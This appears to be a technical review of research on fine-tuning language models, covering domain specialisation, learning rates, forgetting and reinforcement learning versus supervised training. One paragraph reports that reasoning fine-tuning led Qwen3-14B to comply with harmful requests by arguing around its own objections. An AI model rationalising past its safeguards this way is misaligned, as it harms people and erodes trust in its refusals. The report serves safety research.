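*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) reached the more favourable conclusion that fine-tuning generally improves performance on medical tasks. The table shows average accuracy on ten medical tests for three medical models and the general models related to them.

| Model family | General, no instruction training | General, instruction-tuned | Medical |
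|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5 | 69.5 | 72.4 (Aloe-Alpha) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 | 78.3 | 80.2 (Aloe-Beta) |
| Phi-3.5 | Not released | 78.9 | 79.3 (MediPhi) |

The two Aloe models started from base models without instruction training. Aloe-Beta gained 4.9 points over its base model, but ordinary instruction training without medical specialisation gained 3.1 points, so the medical advantage is closer to 2 points. MediPhi started from an instruction-tuned model and gained 0.5 points.

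These averages are also imprecise. Six of the ten tests are MMLU subjects, and their scores are consistent with sets of only 11 to 31 questions. For example, an accuracy of 64.29% matches 9 correct answers out of 14. One college biology question changes the score by 6 percentage points. On the three larger sets of exam-style questions, Aloe-Beta beat the instruction-tuned Qwen model by 1.8 to 3.6 points, while MediPhi scored 0.6 to 2.8 points below its base model. All three medical models did better than the instruction-tuned general models on BioRED, a test of relations between genes, diseases and chemicals, scoring 91% to 92% compared with 72% to 88%.

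Tanwar and colleagues gave all the models the same instructions and did not test the differences for significance, so Jeong and colleagues' objections apply. Another of Tanwar and colleagues' experiments shows how much the test settings can matter. They subtracted from Aloe-Alpha's weights every change made since its base model, which should restore the base model's weights. The restored model averaged 25.3%, but the base model averaged 69.5% in the table above. The 44-point difference presumably comes from the prompt or another test setting.

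Some models that gained accuracy did worse on other measures. On written answers, Aloe-Alpha scored 0.24 on a measure of word overlap with reference texts, compared with 0.32 for the instruction-tuned Llama model. MediPhi put its reasoning between the requested markers in 39% of its answers, compared with 62% for its base model. A modest medical benefit is plausible for Aloe-Beta, but the results do not overturn the finding that many medical models gain little.

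### Financial models and the age of the base model

A specialised model can also fall behind because developers release better general models. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, compared the two kinds of model on FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, inserted errors into the documents, and experts checked them. The 4,123 errors range from impossible dates to misused financial terms and figures that contradict a table in the same document. To score, a model must extract the sentence containing the error and name its type.

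Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B are financial models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write out their reasoning before they answer. The table compares them with that base model and with two models from the next Qwen generation, whose written reasoning can be switched off.

| Model | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General, base of both financial models | 9.9 |
| Fin-R1 | Financial | 3.2 |
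| DianJin-R1-7B | Financial | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Newer general | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Newer general | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | Newer general | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | Newer general | 43.2 |

DianJin-R1-7B scores 24 points below Qwen3-8B, but specialisation did not cause that gap. Financial training raised DianJin's score 6.0 points above that of its older base model. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model, scores 7.6 points higher than the same base model without reasoning, and reasoning adds another 22.6. A bank choosing between the two would do better with Qwen3-8B.

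Some of DianJin's 6 points may come from learning to reason rather than learning about finance. Testing a version of Qwen2.5-7B with the same amount of general reasoning training would separate the two effects, but He and colleagues did not do this. The gains suggest that learning about finance also helped somewhat, since DianJin's F1 rose from 8.3 to 17.2 on errors that require financial knowledge, but only from 14.7 to 18.7 on errors that a non-expert could spot.

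Fin-R1, by contrast, became worse at a task within its own domain. Its F1 on errors that a non-expert could spot fell from 14.7 to 5.6, mainly because it found fewer of them. It may have become less able to follow the unfamiliar instructions, since a loss of financial knowledge would not explain the drop, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. Training on non-financial material can do similar damage. A version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained further on general reasoning scored 23.3, compared with 40.0 for Qwen3-8B itself.

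Training on the task itself worked better. He et al. fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on documents with errors inserted by the same process, and its F1 rose from 43.2 to 53.9. Some of this gain may come from learning how GPT-4o writes errors, since it wrote both the training and test errors. Scores on other financial tasks, including translation and multiple-choice questions, rose or fell by at most 2.2 points, but these results show little about accuracy outside finance.

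### Whether general scores predict financial scores

Tang and Yang (2024), in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, examined whether general benchmarks predict how well embedding models perform in finance. If they did, a buyer could choose the general model with the highest score. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Search engines use embeddings to find passages that match a question.

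MTEB is a standard general benchmark for text-embedding models. Tang and Yang built a financial counterpart, FinMTEB, from 64 datasets covering seven kinds of task, including search, classification and grouping similar texts. They tested seven general models on it.

| Model | MTEB | FinMTEB |
|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.7 | 63.1 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.2 | 60.0 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.6 | 64.8 |
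| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.2 | 59.0 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.3 | 61.4 |
| instructor-base | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.5 | 54.3 |

All seven scored lower on FinMTEB. The gap remained when Tang and Yang compared datasets of similar complexity, which they measured by sentence structure and how often GPT-4o mini answered wrongly, among other things. These measures miss some things that make a dataset hard, such as unclear labels.

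They then compared the models' rankings on the two benchmarks for each kind of task and found no significant correlation. The rank correlations ranged from −0.80 for classification to 0.60 for summarisation, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. But the reported p-values match a sample of only five models. With so few models, a correlation must be at least 0.9 to be significant, so the test would have missed most real relationships.

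By contrast, the overall MTEB and FinMTEB averages in the table have a rank correlation of 0.75, which is close to significance for seven models. The two weakest models on MTEB are also the two weakest on FinMTEB. The rankings agree less at the top, where the best model on FinMTEB is only third on MTEB. For these models, the MTEB average helped rule out weak candidates but was not useful for choosing among the leaders.

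In *FinMTEB*, Tang and Yang (2025) tested 15 models and concluded that general benchmarks predict financial performance poorly. Their main evidence is an analysis of variance, which found that scores differed significantly between the general and financial benchmarks. A difference in scores does not show that the models ranked differently. If every model scored exactly 5 points lower on finance, the general scores would still predict the financial ones perfectly.

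In the larger study, Tang and Yang also measured the effect of financial training by fine-tuning e5-mistral-7b-instruct on synthetic financial questions and passages for only 100 steps. On a scale of 0 to 100, the resulting model, Fin-E5, averaged 67.7 on FinMTEB, compared with 64.8 for its base model. Its gains of 11 points on classification and 4 on search were statistically significant, but its declines on summarisation and grouping were not. Overall, Fin-E5 performed as well as voyage-3-large, the best commercial model in the comparison.

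Such an advantage can quickly become outdated, as FinBERT's did. FinBERT averaged 42.1 against 34.2 for BERT, but instructor-base, a newer general model of the same size, averaged 58.9. Even a simple method that represents text by word counts averaged 45.0. Fin-E5 has a much stronger base model, and its gain of 2.9 points took little training. Whether that gain is worthwhile for a company that also searches non-financial text depends on Fin-E5's accuracy on that text, which a financial benchmark cannot measure.

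## Shopping and medical models trained at different learning rates

The learning rate, which scales every training step, partly determines how much accuracy a specialised model loses outside its domain. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the forgetting in earlier papers came from learning rates that were too high. Many of those papers used 5e-6 (0.000005) or 2e-5 (0.00002). Lin and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning at 1e-6 avoided most of the loss and usually taught the specialist task about as well as the higher rates did.

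They chose two tasks on which open models did badly, since developers have the most reason to specialise a model for such tasks. In MedCalc, a model reads a short patient note and makes a clinical calculation, such as a stroke risk score. The dataset has about 10,100 training examples with worked reasoning and 1,050 test examples. In ESCI, a model decides whether a product is an exact match for a shopping query, a substitute, a complement (such as socks for "running shoes") or irrelevant. One ESCI training set has 49,000 examples with only the labels, and the other has 34,176 examples with added reasoning written by the general model Qwen2.5-72B.

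About 65% of the 10,000 ESCI test items are exact matches. Lin and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each of the four labels. A model that always answered "exact" would score about 65% on ordinary accuracy but only 25% on balanced accuracy.

Their general score is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. They left out any benchmark on which the base model scored below 50%, so the score for Gemma3-4B covers only IFEval and GSM8K. They trained each model for up to 20 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on the specialist task. They describe a separate validation set for ESCI but none for MedCalc, so the MedCalc scores may not come from held-out data.

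### A fivefold increase in the learning rate

The table shows the percentage scores of models fine-tuned on MedCalc at two learning rates, with all weights updated.

| Model | MedCalc at 1e-6 | MedCalc at 5e-6 | General at 1e-6 | General at 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

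On average, the higher rate raised MedCalc scores by 2.4 points and lowered general benchmark scores by 31 points. Each MedCalc score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-3B is probably real, but the differences for the other two models could be due to chance. The losses on the general benchmarks are far too large to be due to chance. In the charts, which also cover a rate of 2e-5 and ESCI, lower rates consistently gave a better combination of specialist and general accuracy.

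The learning rate alone can therefore cause a drop this large in general scores. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general scores fell by an average of 33.2 points after fine-tuning. Without results at several learning rates, it is unclear how much of such a loss is unavoidable.

Some loss remained even at the low learning rate of 1e-6. Lin and colleagues give the base models' scores only as points on charts, but the results for Gemma3-4B allow a rough estimate. Its general score rose from 67.3 to 76.4 when its fine-tuned weights were averaged with the base model's weights. Averaging moves a model back towards its base, so the base model probably scored at least 76. Fine-tuning at the low rate would then have lowered Gemma's score by about 9 points or more.

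Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate sometimes gave noticeably lower accuracy on the specialist task. It can also require long training. At 1e-6, Gemma3-4B reached its best MedCalc score only after about 12 passes through the data.

A learning rate can also be too low. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model specialised in code, on 395,000 mathematics examples. A rate of 5e-6 gave the best balance, while 5e-7 limited the model's progress in mathematics. Part of the difference from MedCalc may come from the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update), which was 128 for mathematics and 16 for MedCalc. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the best rate for LoRA training rises in proportion to the batch size.

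The measured loss also depends on the general benchmark. At a learning rate of 5e-6, the models lost less on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag than on the main general score. Lin and colleagues suggest that short answers are easier to preserve than long reasoning or code. The bank's model also lost much less on MMLU than on IFEval, though correct guesses hide part of the loss on multiple-choice tests.

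### Forgetting as extra code length

Lin and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate by treating a language model as a compressor. A good compressor gives short codes to predictable text. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, the ideal code for that token is −log₂ p bits long. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. Apart from the choice of units, the code length of a text equals the loss that training is meant to reduce.

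Specialisation then shortens the code for domain text and may lengthen it for general text. If training lowers the probability of the correct token in a general text from 0.8 to 0.4, encoding that token takes one more bit. In this theory, forgetting is the average number of extra bits on general text.

The next part of the theory approximates how one training step changes the model's probabilities:

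new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1−λ) × (target probability)^λ

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The step size λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower learning rate makes it smaller. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives the right one a probability of 1% when the target is 99%. A step with λ = 0.5 raises the probability to 50%, while λ = 0.1 raises it only to about 2.5%.

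Now fix the improvement on domain text at Δ bits. Under certain assumptions, the loss on general text has an upper bound:

extra bits on general text ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. The second term, unlike the first, also depends on the step size λ, because each step adds an error roughly proportional to λ². If λ is halved, training needs about twice as many steps for the same improvement, but each step adds only a quarter of the error, so the total error is halved.

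In an invented example with k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and an improvement of 2 bits, the bound is 0.2 + 2λ, which gives 0.4 extra bits at λ = 0.1 and 0.24 at λ = 0.02. No step size brings the bound below 0.2, so the theorem does not guarantee that very small steps eliminate forgetting.

The theorem also doesn't prove that smaller steps reduce forgetting, because an upper bound only limits how large the loss can be. In the example, the loss could be 0.05 bits at both step sizes, or even rise from 0.05 to 0.1 with the smaller step, without breaking either bound. The evidence for the effect comes from the experiments, though the theorem makes their results less surprising.

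The bound also relies on strong assumptions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for a training step only approximates real fine-tuning. They also assume that only a few tokens need a large change and that training on those tokens has a small effect on the others. The proof treats some quantities as fixed when the number of steps changes, although they depend on the path training takes.

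Code length also differs from accuracy. A model can assign a lower probability to a right answer and still give it, or it can have learned the answer and fail IFEval because of the format. The theory also doesn't show how to find the best learning rate, which Lin and colleagues leave to future work.

### Why improbable tokens matter most

In the bound, both constants depend mainly on how much training changes the model's predictions for hard tokens, those it gave a low probability. This is because a training step pushes on the correct token's raw score (before conversion to a probability) in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%, so one hard token pushes about as strongly as 99 easy ones. A stronger push is more likely to disturb the model's answers on other text.

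Most tokens in the MedCalc training set are easy to predict. Across six models, the median probability of a target token was close to 1 before training, although the models did badly on the test. The hard tokens tend to come early in the reasoning or in specialist details, such as the number 3 in a conversion factor for a drug dose. Some are hard because the model lacks the knowledge, and others because the text is written in an unfamiliar style. A developer cannot simply remove the first kind, because the model needs to learn from them.

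This account may also explain why training on labels alone can tolerate larger steps. A label is only a few tokens long, so it contains few hard tokens, while worked reasoning can contain many. According to a second theorem, the largest step size that guarantees a given limit on forgetting is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens per example. Cutting s from 100 to 4 would allow steps five times as large.

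The ESCI results are consistent with this. When the models trained only on labels, a learning rate of 5e-6 gave about as good a trade-off as 1e-6, but when they trained with reasoning, 1e-6 was better. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of hard tokens, because the two training sets also differ in number of examples, answer length and text source. Training a model to write reasoning in a new style may change its answers to GSM8K questions more than training it to write a single label, even if both involved equally few hard tokens.

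### Giving hard tokens less weight

Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) reduces the influence of hard tokens during training. It multiplies the loss for each token by a weight:

weight = p^(1/τ), with a minimum of 0.01

The formula comes from minimising the weighted loss plus a penalty, scaled by τ, for concentrating the weight on a few tokens. At τ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a weight of 0.04. TALR recalculates the weights at every step, so a hard token counts for more as the model learns it. For each batch, it resets τ to the median of the examples' average losses.

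The table compares TALR with four alternatives on MedCalc, with scores averaged over the same three models. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. Weight averaging merges the fine-tuned model with the base model.

| Method | MedCalc at 1e-6 | General at 1e-6 | MedCalc at 5e-6 | General at 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
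| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| L2 regularisation | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

TALR is most useful at the higher rate, where it raises the general score by 12 points and lowers the MedCalc score by less than 2. FLOW, an earlier method that sets one weight per example before training, raises the general score by only 7 points. At 1e-6, TALR raises the general score by 2.5 points but lowers the MedCalc score by 3.3, so it is not clearly better than standard fine-tuning at that rate.

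Lowering the learning rate preserves more general accuracy than any of the added methods. Standard fine-tuning at 1e-6 scores 19 points higher on the general benchmarks than TALR at 5e-6, and only 0.8 points lower on MedCalc. It also beats weight averaging at 5e-6 on both measures. Lin and colleagues did not report MedCalc results at rates between 1e-6 and 5e-6, so it is unclear whether standard fine-tuning at a rate such as 2e-6 would match TALR's best results.

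Weight averaging kept much less of the specialist gain here than the 75% in the idealised calculation for a halfway merge. At a learning rate of 1e-6, the averaged model scored 19.8 and the specialist 53.4, so averaging kept at most 37% of the gain, whatever the base model's score. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, a penalty on KL divergence from the base model had little effect, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and a stronger penalty might have done more.

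The choice of τ has a large effect. At a learning rate of 5e-6, Qwen3-4B reached only 21.7% on MedCalc with τ fixed at 1, compared with 58.3% when TALR adjusted it. Lin and colleagues say that the fixed setting gives hard tokens too little weight. This is puzzling because the adjusted setting gives those tokens more weight only when τ is above 1, which requires the typical example to have an average loss above 1. That is equivalent to a geometric mean token probability below 37%, which seems unlikely when most tokens have probabilities near 1.

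A closely related method also provides conflicting evidence. *On the Generalization of SFT* introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, as TALR does at τ = 1. Dynamic Fine-Tuning outperformed standard fine-tuning on several difficult tests. The best weighting may depend on whether the model already has the knowledge a task requires.

### LoRA at an unsuitable learning rate

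The LoRA results in the table are a poor guide to the method because both learning rates are probably far too low for it. LoRA normally starts with the matrix B set to zero, so the adapter has no effect until B grows, which happens slowly at a low learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested a range of rates for every condition and found that LoRA's best rate was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. With suitable rates, the two methods learned equally well from small and medium-sized datasets. The company's user guide, *lora primer*, warns that people often keep the rate for full fine-tuning by mistake when they switch to LoRA.

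Other experiments support this. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained models to recognise unsafe prompts, found that the best learning rates were 5e-5 for LoRA and 5e-6 for full fine-tuning. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), LLaMA-2-7B trained with LoRA averaged 77.6% accuracy at about 2e-4, but only 66.2% at 5e-5 and 61.1% at 5e-4. The higher of the two rates in the MedCalc table is a tenth of the lowest rate in the LLaMA-2-7B experiment. The best rate for LoRA is not always ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), the two may coincide if the adapter starts from different initial values.

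Lin and colleagues' own figures suggest that their LoRA models were undertrained. Raising the learning rate from 1e-6 to 5e-6 increased average MedCalc accuracy from 18.1% to 26.6%. For the two Qwen models, the average general score fell only from 67.4 to 66.2. A further increase in the learning rate might have raised MedCalc accuracy much more, but how far general accuracy would have fallen is unknown.

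LoRA's low general average comes mostly from Gemma3-4B, which scored 12.41% at both learning rates. Two differently trained models are unlikely to have the same score to two decimal places, especially when their MedCalc accuracy differs by 16 points. A fault in the test is more likely than forgetting to explain the match. For example, both models could have returned empty answers to the general questions.

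### When a lower rate makes the loss look worse

If training is short, a lower learning rate can lead to a larger fall in general scores. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without instruction training, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, step-by-step solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The table shows percentage scores on mathematics (MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and following instructions (IFEval).

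| Training | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| 1e-5, one pass | 82.2 | 34.4 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| 1e-5, two passes | 88.9 | 38.2 | 69.4 | 41.6 |
| 5e-5, one pass | 90.5 | 42.2 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| 5e-5, eight passes | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |

After one pass, the IFEval score had fallen by 24 points at the lower rate and by 10 at the higher one. After eight passes at the higher rate, it was above its starting value. Ren and colleagues call this pattern dip and recovery. Averaged over three runs of the eight-pass training, the score dropped to 35.6 after 20 steps, then rose to 58.2 after 80 steps and 68.4 after 640. The model trained at the lower rate had probably not recovered when its training ended.

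Much of the dip probably comes from responses that reached the 32,768-token limit before they finished. After 20 steps, the average response to an IFEval question was about 28,000 tokens long, up from 3,700 before training. The model had learned to write long reasoning before it learned to end it. By the last step, the average was back down to 3,800 tokens.

These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues, who trained their models for up to 20 passes, which leaves time to recover from an early dip. The two studies' learning rates are also not directly comparable, because Ren and colleagues used batches of 256 examples instead of 16. If the best rate for full fine-tuning also rises in proportion to batch size, 5e-5 in their experiment corresponds to about 3e-6 on MedCalc, and 1e-5 to about 6e-7. Ren and colleagues also found that very high learning rates do harm. At a constant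 1e-4 for 16 passes, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

The training text matters as well as the learning rate. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on solutions to the same problems written by people, who sometimes skipped steps. After eight passes at 5e-5, its scores fell to 52.8 on IFEval and 20.4 on LiveCodeBench, and its mathematics did not improve. With short solutions by Qwen3-32B, the scores rose to 71.7 and 40.3. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the solutions. Style may also have contributed, since text by a related model probably contains fewer tokens to which Qwen3-14B assigns low probability.

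Recovery also depended on the model. With the same training, Qwen3-14B improved on a wide range of tests, while Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse on all of them. Lin and colleagues used models of 3 to 4 billion weights for their main MedCalc comparison and lacked the computing resources to check whether larger models behave the same way.

A model can recover its general benchmark scores and still behave worse in ways the benchmarks don't test. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and found that training on long mathematical reasoning made the models much more likely to comply. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning had a much smaller effect. After the long-reasoning training, 67% of Qwen3-14B's responses, up from 6% before, argued around the model's own objections, for example by treating a request as educational.

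## Supervised learning and reinforcement learning compared on the same task

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own answers to each question, and training makes the ones rewarded as good more probable.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on the same questions. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept much more of their general ability. The researchers attribute this to how far each method moves a model's answers from those of the base model. Other studies have found the same difference, but there is now good evidence that taking smaller steps in supervised training can remove much of it.

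### The comparison at equal accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use (writing correct calls to other software). Other language models wrote the worked answers for the supervised runs in mathematics and chemistry. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question (64 here), then makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers received 0.

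The researchers measured how well the models retained general abilities using HellaSwag, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the best general score each method reached at each level of new-task accuracy. Comparing one run of each method could mislead, because more training tends to raise accuracy on the new task and lower general scores.

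General scores stayed nearly flat under reinforcement learning as accuracy on the new task rose, but they fell under supervised training. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with substantial drops in general scores. The paper shows these results only as curves. For models with similar new-task accuracy, the researchers also measured whether each model still represented the same Wikipedia paragraphs as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means no change from the base model, the reinforcement-trained model scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56.

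*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) gives exact scores from a separate comparison. The table shows each model's gain on the task it was trained on and its average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
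|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The closest match in gains is Qwen on MMLU. Supervised training gained 1 point more there and lost 14.4 points more elsewhere.

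### KL divergence as a measure of distance

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a base model and a specialised model answering the same question, it is:

KL = sum over all answers of [base probability × log₂(base probability ÷ specialised probability)]

Suppose the question is how many legs a spider has, and the base model gives only three answers. Two specialised models are each right 99% of the time.

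| Answer | Base model | Specialised model A | Specialised model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 60% | 66% | 1% |
| "Eight" | 30% | 33% | 98% |
| "6" | 10% | 1% | 1% |

For model A, the three terms are −0.08, −0.04 and 0.33, which sum to 0.21 bits. For model B, they are 3.54, −0.51 and 0.33, which sum to 3.36 bits. Model B is therefore 16 times as far from the base model as model A is, although the two are equally accurate. The extra distance comes mainly from "8", a correct answer that the base model gave most often and model B almost never gives. These are the same bits as in the code-length theory of forgetting, because KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the base model's answers with the specialised model's code.

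Shenfeld and colleagues claim that this distance, measured on questions from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets on everything else. If so, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing the model's old abilities. In their language-model experiments, a curve based on KL divergence alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and both training methods followed the same curve.

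### Why a model's own answers keep it close

In 100 attempts at the spider question, the base model would answer "8" about 60 times, "Eight" 30 times and "6" 10 times. Training that rewards only correct answers reinforces "8" and "Eight" in the model's existing two-to-one ratio, and the result resembles model A. Supervised training on a dataset in which every answer is "Eight" produces something like model B.

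A short derivation shows that the first result is the nearest one possible. Let *q* be any model that always answers correctly, and let *c* be the base model's own correct answers, here two thirds "8" and one third "Eight". Then:

KL(q, base) = KL(q, c) − log₂(0.9)

The 0.9 is the base model's share of correct answers, so the last term adds 0.15 bits for every *q*. The other term is zero only if *q* gives the same answers as *c* in the same proportions. A model that always answers "Eight" is 1.74 bits away.

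Shenfeld and colleagues extend this to repeated training steps and prove that, under certain assumptions, reinforcement learning converges on the nearest fully correct model. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet these assumptions. The proof also uses the divergence from the specialised model to the base, whereas their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the base to the specialised model.

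Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training because it can learn from wrong answers. To test whether this affects forgetting, the researchers tried four methods on the chemistry questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also used wrong answers. The model forgot less with both methods that used its own answers, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether wrong ones were included.

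Training a model on its own answers does not always prevent losses on other tasks. Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the initial model and used them for ordinary supervised training. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on a larger model's answers and 0.3 after reinforcement learning. In tests with two Qwen models, collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the loss on other tasks to little or nothing. By the derivation above, a model's own answers should move it only a short way from its base, but large steps on a fixed set of them can evidently move it far.

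### An experiment with handwritten digits

Shenfeld and colleagues also built an experiment small enough that they could train hundreds of models to completion. They first trained a network of roughly half a million weights on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then continued training it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised the clothing.

The digit task was to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. One supervised dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit either 0 or 4 and each odd digit either 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer.

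The supervised models forgot more about clothing at the same accuracy on digits. The two supervised datasets also gave different trade-offs, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results from all the methods fell on one curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation. KL divergence in the opposite direction accounted for 93%, and measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%.

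The researchers then calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base network. Supervised training on these labels preserved more of the network's earlier ability than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a reinforcement-trained network did about as well as reinforcement learning. The choice among correct answers, rather than the training method, therefore determined how much the network preserved. The experiment used a tiny network and tested only one previously learned task, so it is weak evidence about how a language model loses many different abilities.

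### Whether the relation holds across models

KL divergence and forgetting are less closely related in other language-model experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between them across models, methods and tasks, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergences and the smallest losses, but among supervised runs a larger divergence often did not come with a larger loss. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on its own answers to MMLU questions gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while training it on a larger model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points.

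KL divergences are also hard to compare between tasks. Llama 3.2 1B had a divergence of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on Countdown but lost no accuracy on other tasks. Supervised training on its own MMLU answers produced a divergence of only 39.3 but the 34.6-point loss. A developer could therefore use KL divergence to compare runs on one task, but no general threshold marks a safe divergence.

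*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether divergence is related to losses in mathematics and instruction following, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. After training on new facts, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. After training on biomedical questions, three of the four were negative. Each correlation is based on only six runs and would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so these results neither confirm nor refute the relation.

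Model size may matter too. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL divergence grew, but less so in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found the same trade-off in supervised Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance and found that two models had moved almost equally far from the base, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

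There is also a theoretical reason to expect exceptions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the base model on the new task protects old abilities only when the new and old texts are similar enough. For example, a model trained on chemistry could answer chemistry questions almost as before but answer questions about poetry differently. Reinforcement learning can cause losses even within one subject. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) recorded lasting losses on individual mathematics problems during reinforcement learning, and reduced them by mixing in earlier problems.

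### Confident conflicts

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces forgetting to particular tokens in the training text, called confident conflicts. These occur where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token but the text contains another. For example, the model predicts "ball", but the text has "truncated icosahedron". Confident conflicts are rare in a model's own answers, because a model seldom picks a token to which it assigns such a low probability.

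Probability alone does not identify these conflicts, because a token can also be improbable when the model has no firm expectation. Entropy separates the two cases. It is zero when a model is certain of the next token and highest when many tokens are equally likely. The proposed method multiplies the loss for each token by a weight:

weight = entropy of the 20 most probable tokens ÷ ln 20

Suppose the model gives the token in the training text a probability of 5%. If it gives the other 95% to a single token, the weight is 0.07, and the model learns little from the training token. If it instead spreads the other 95% evenly over 19 tokens, the weight is 1. TALR would treat the two cases alike because it uses only the training token's own probability.

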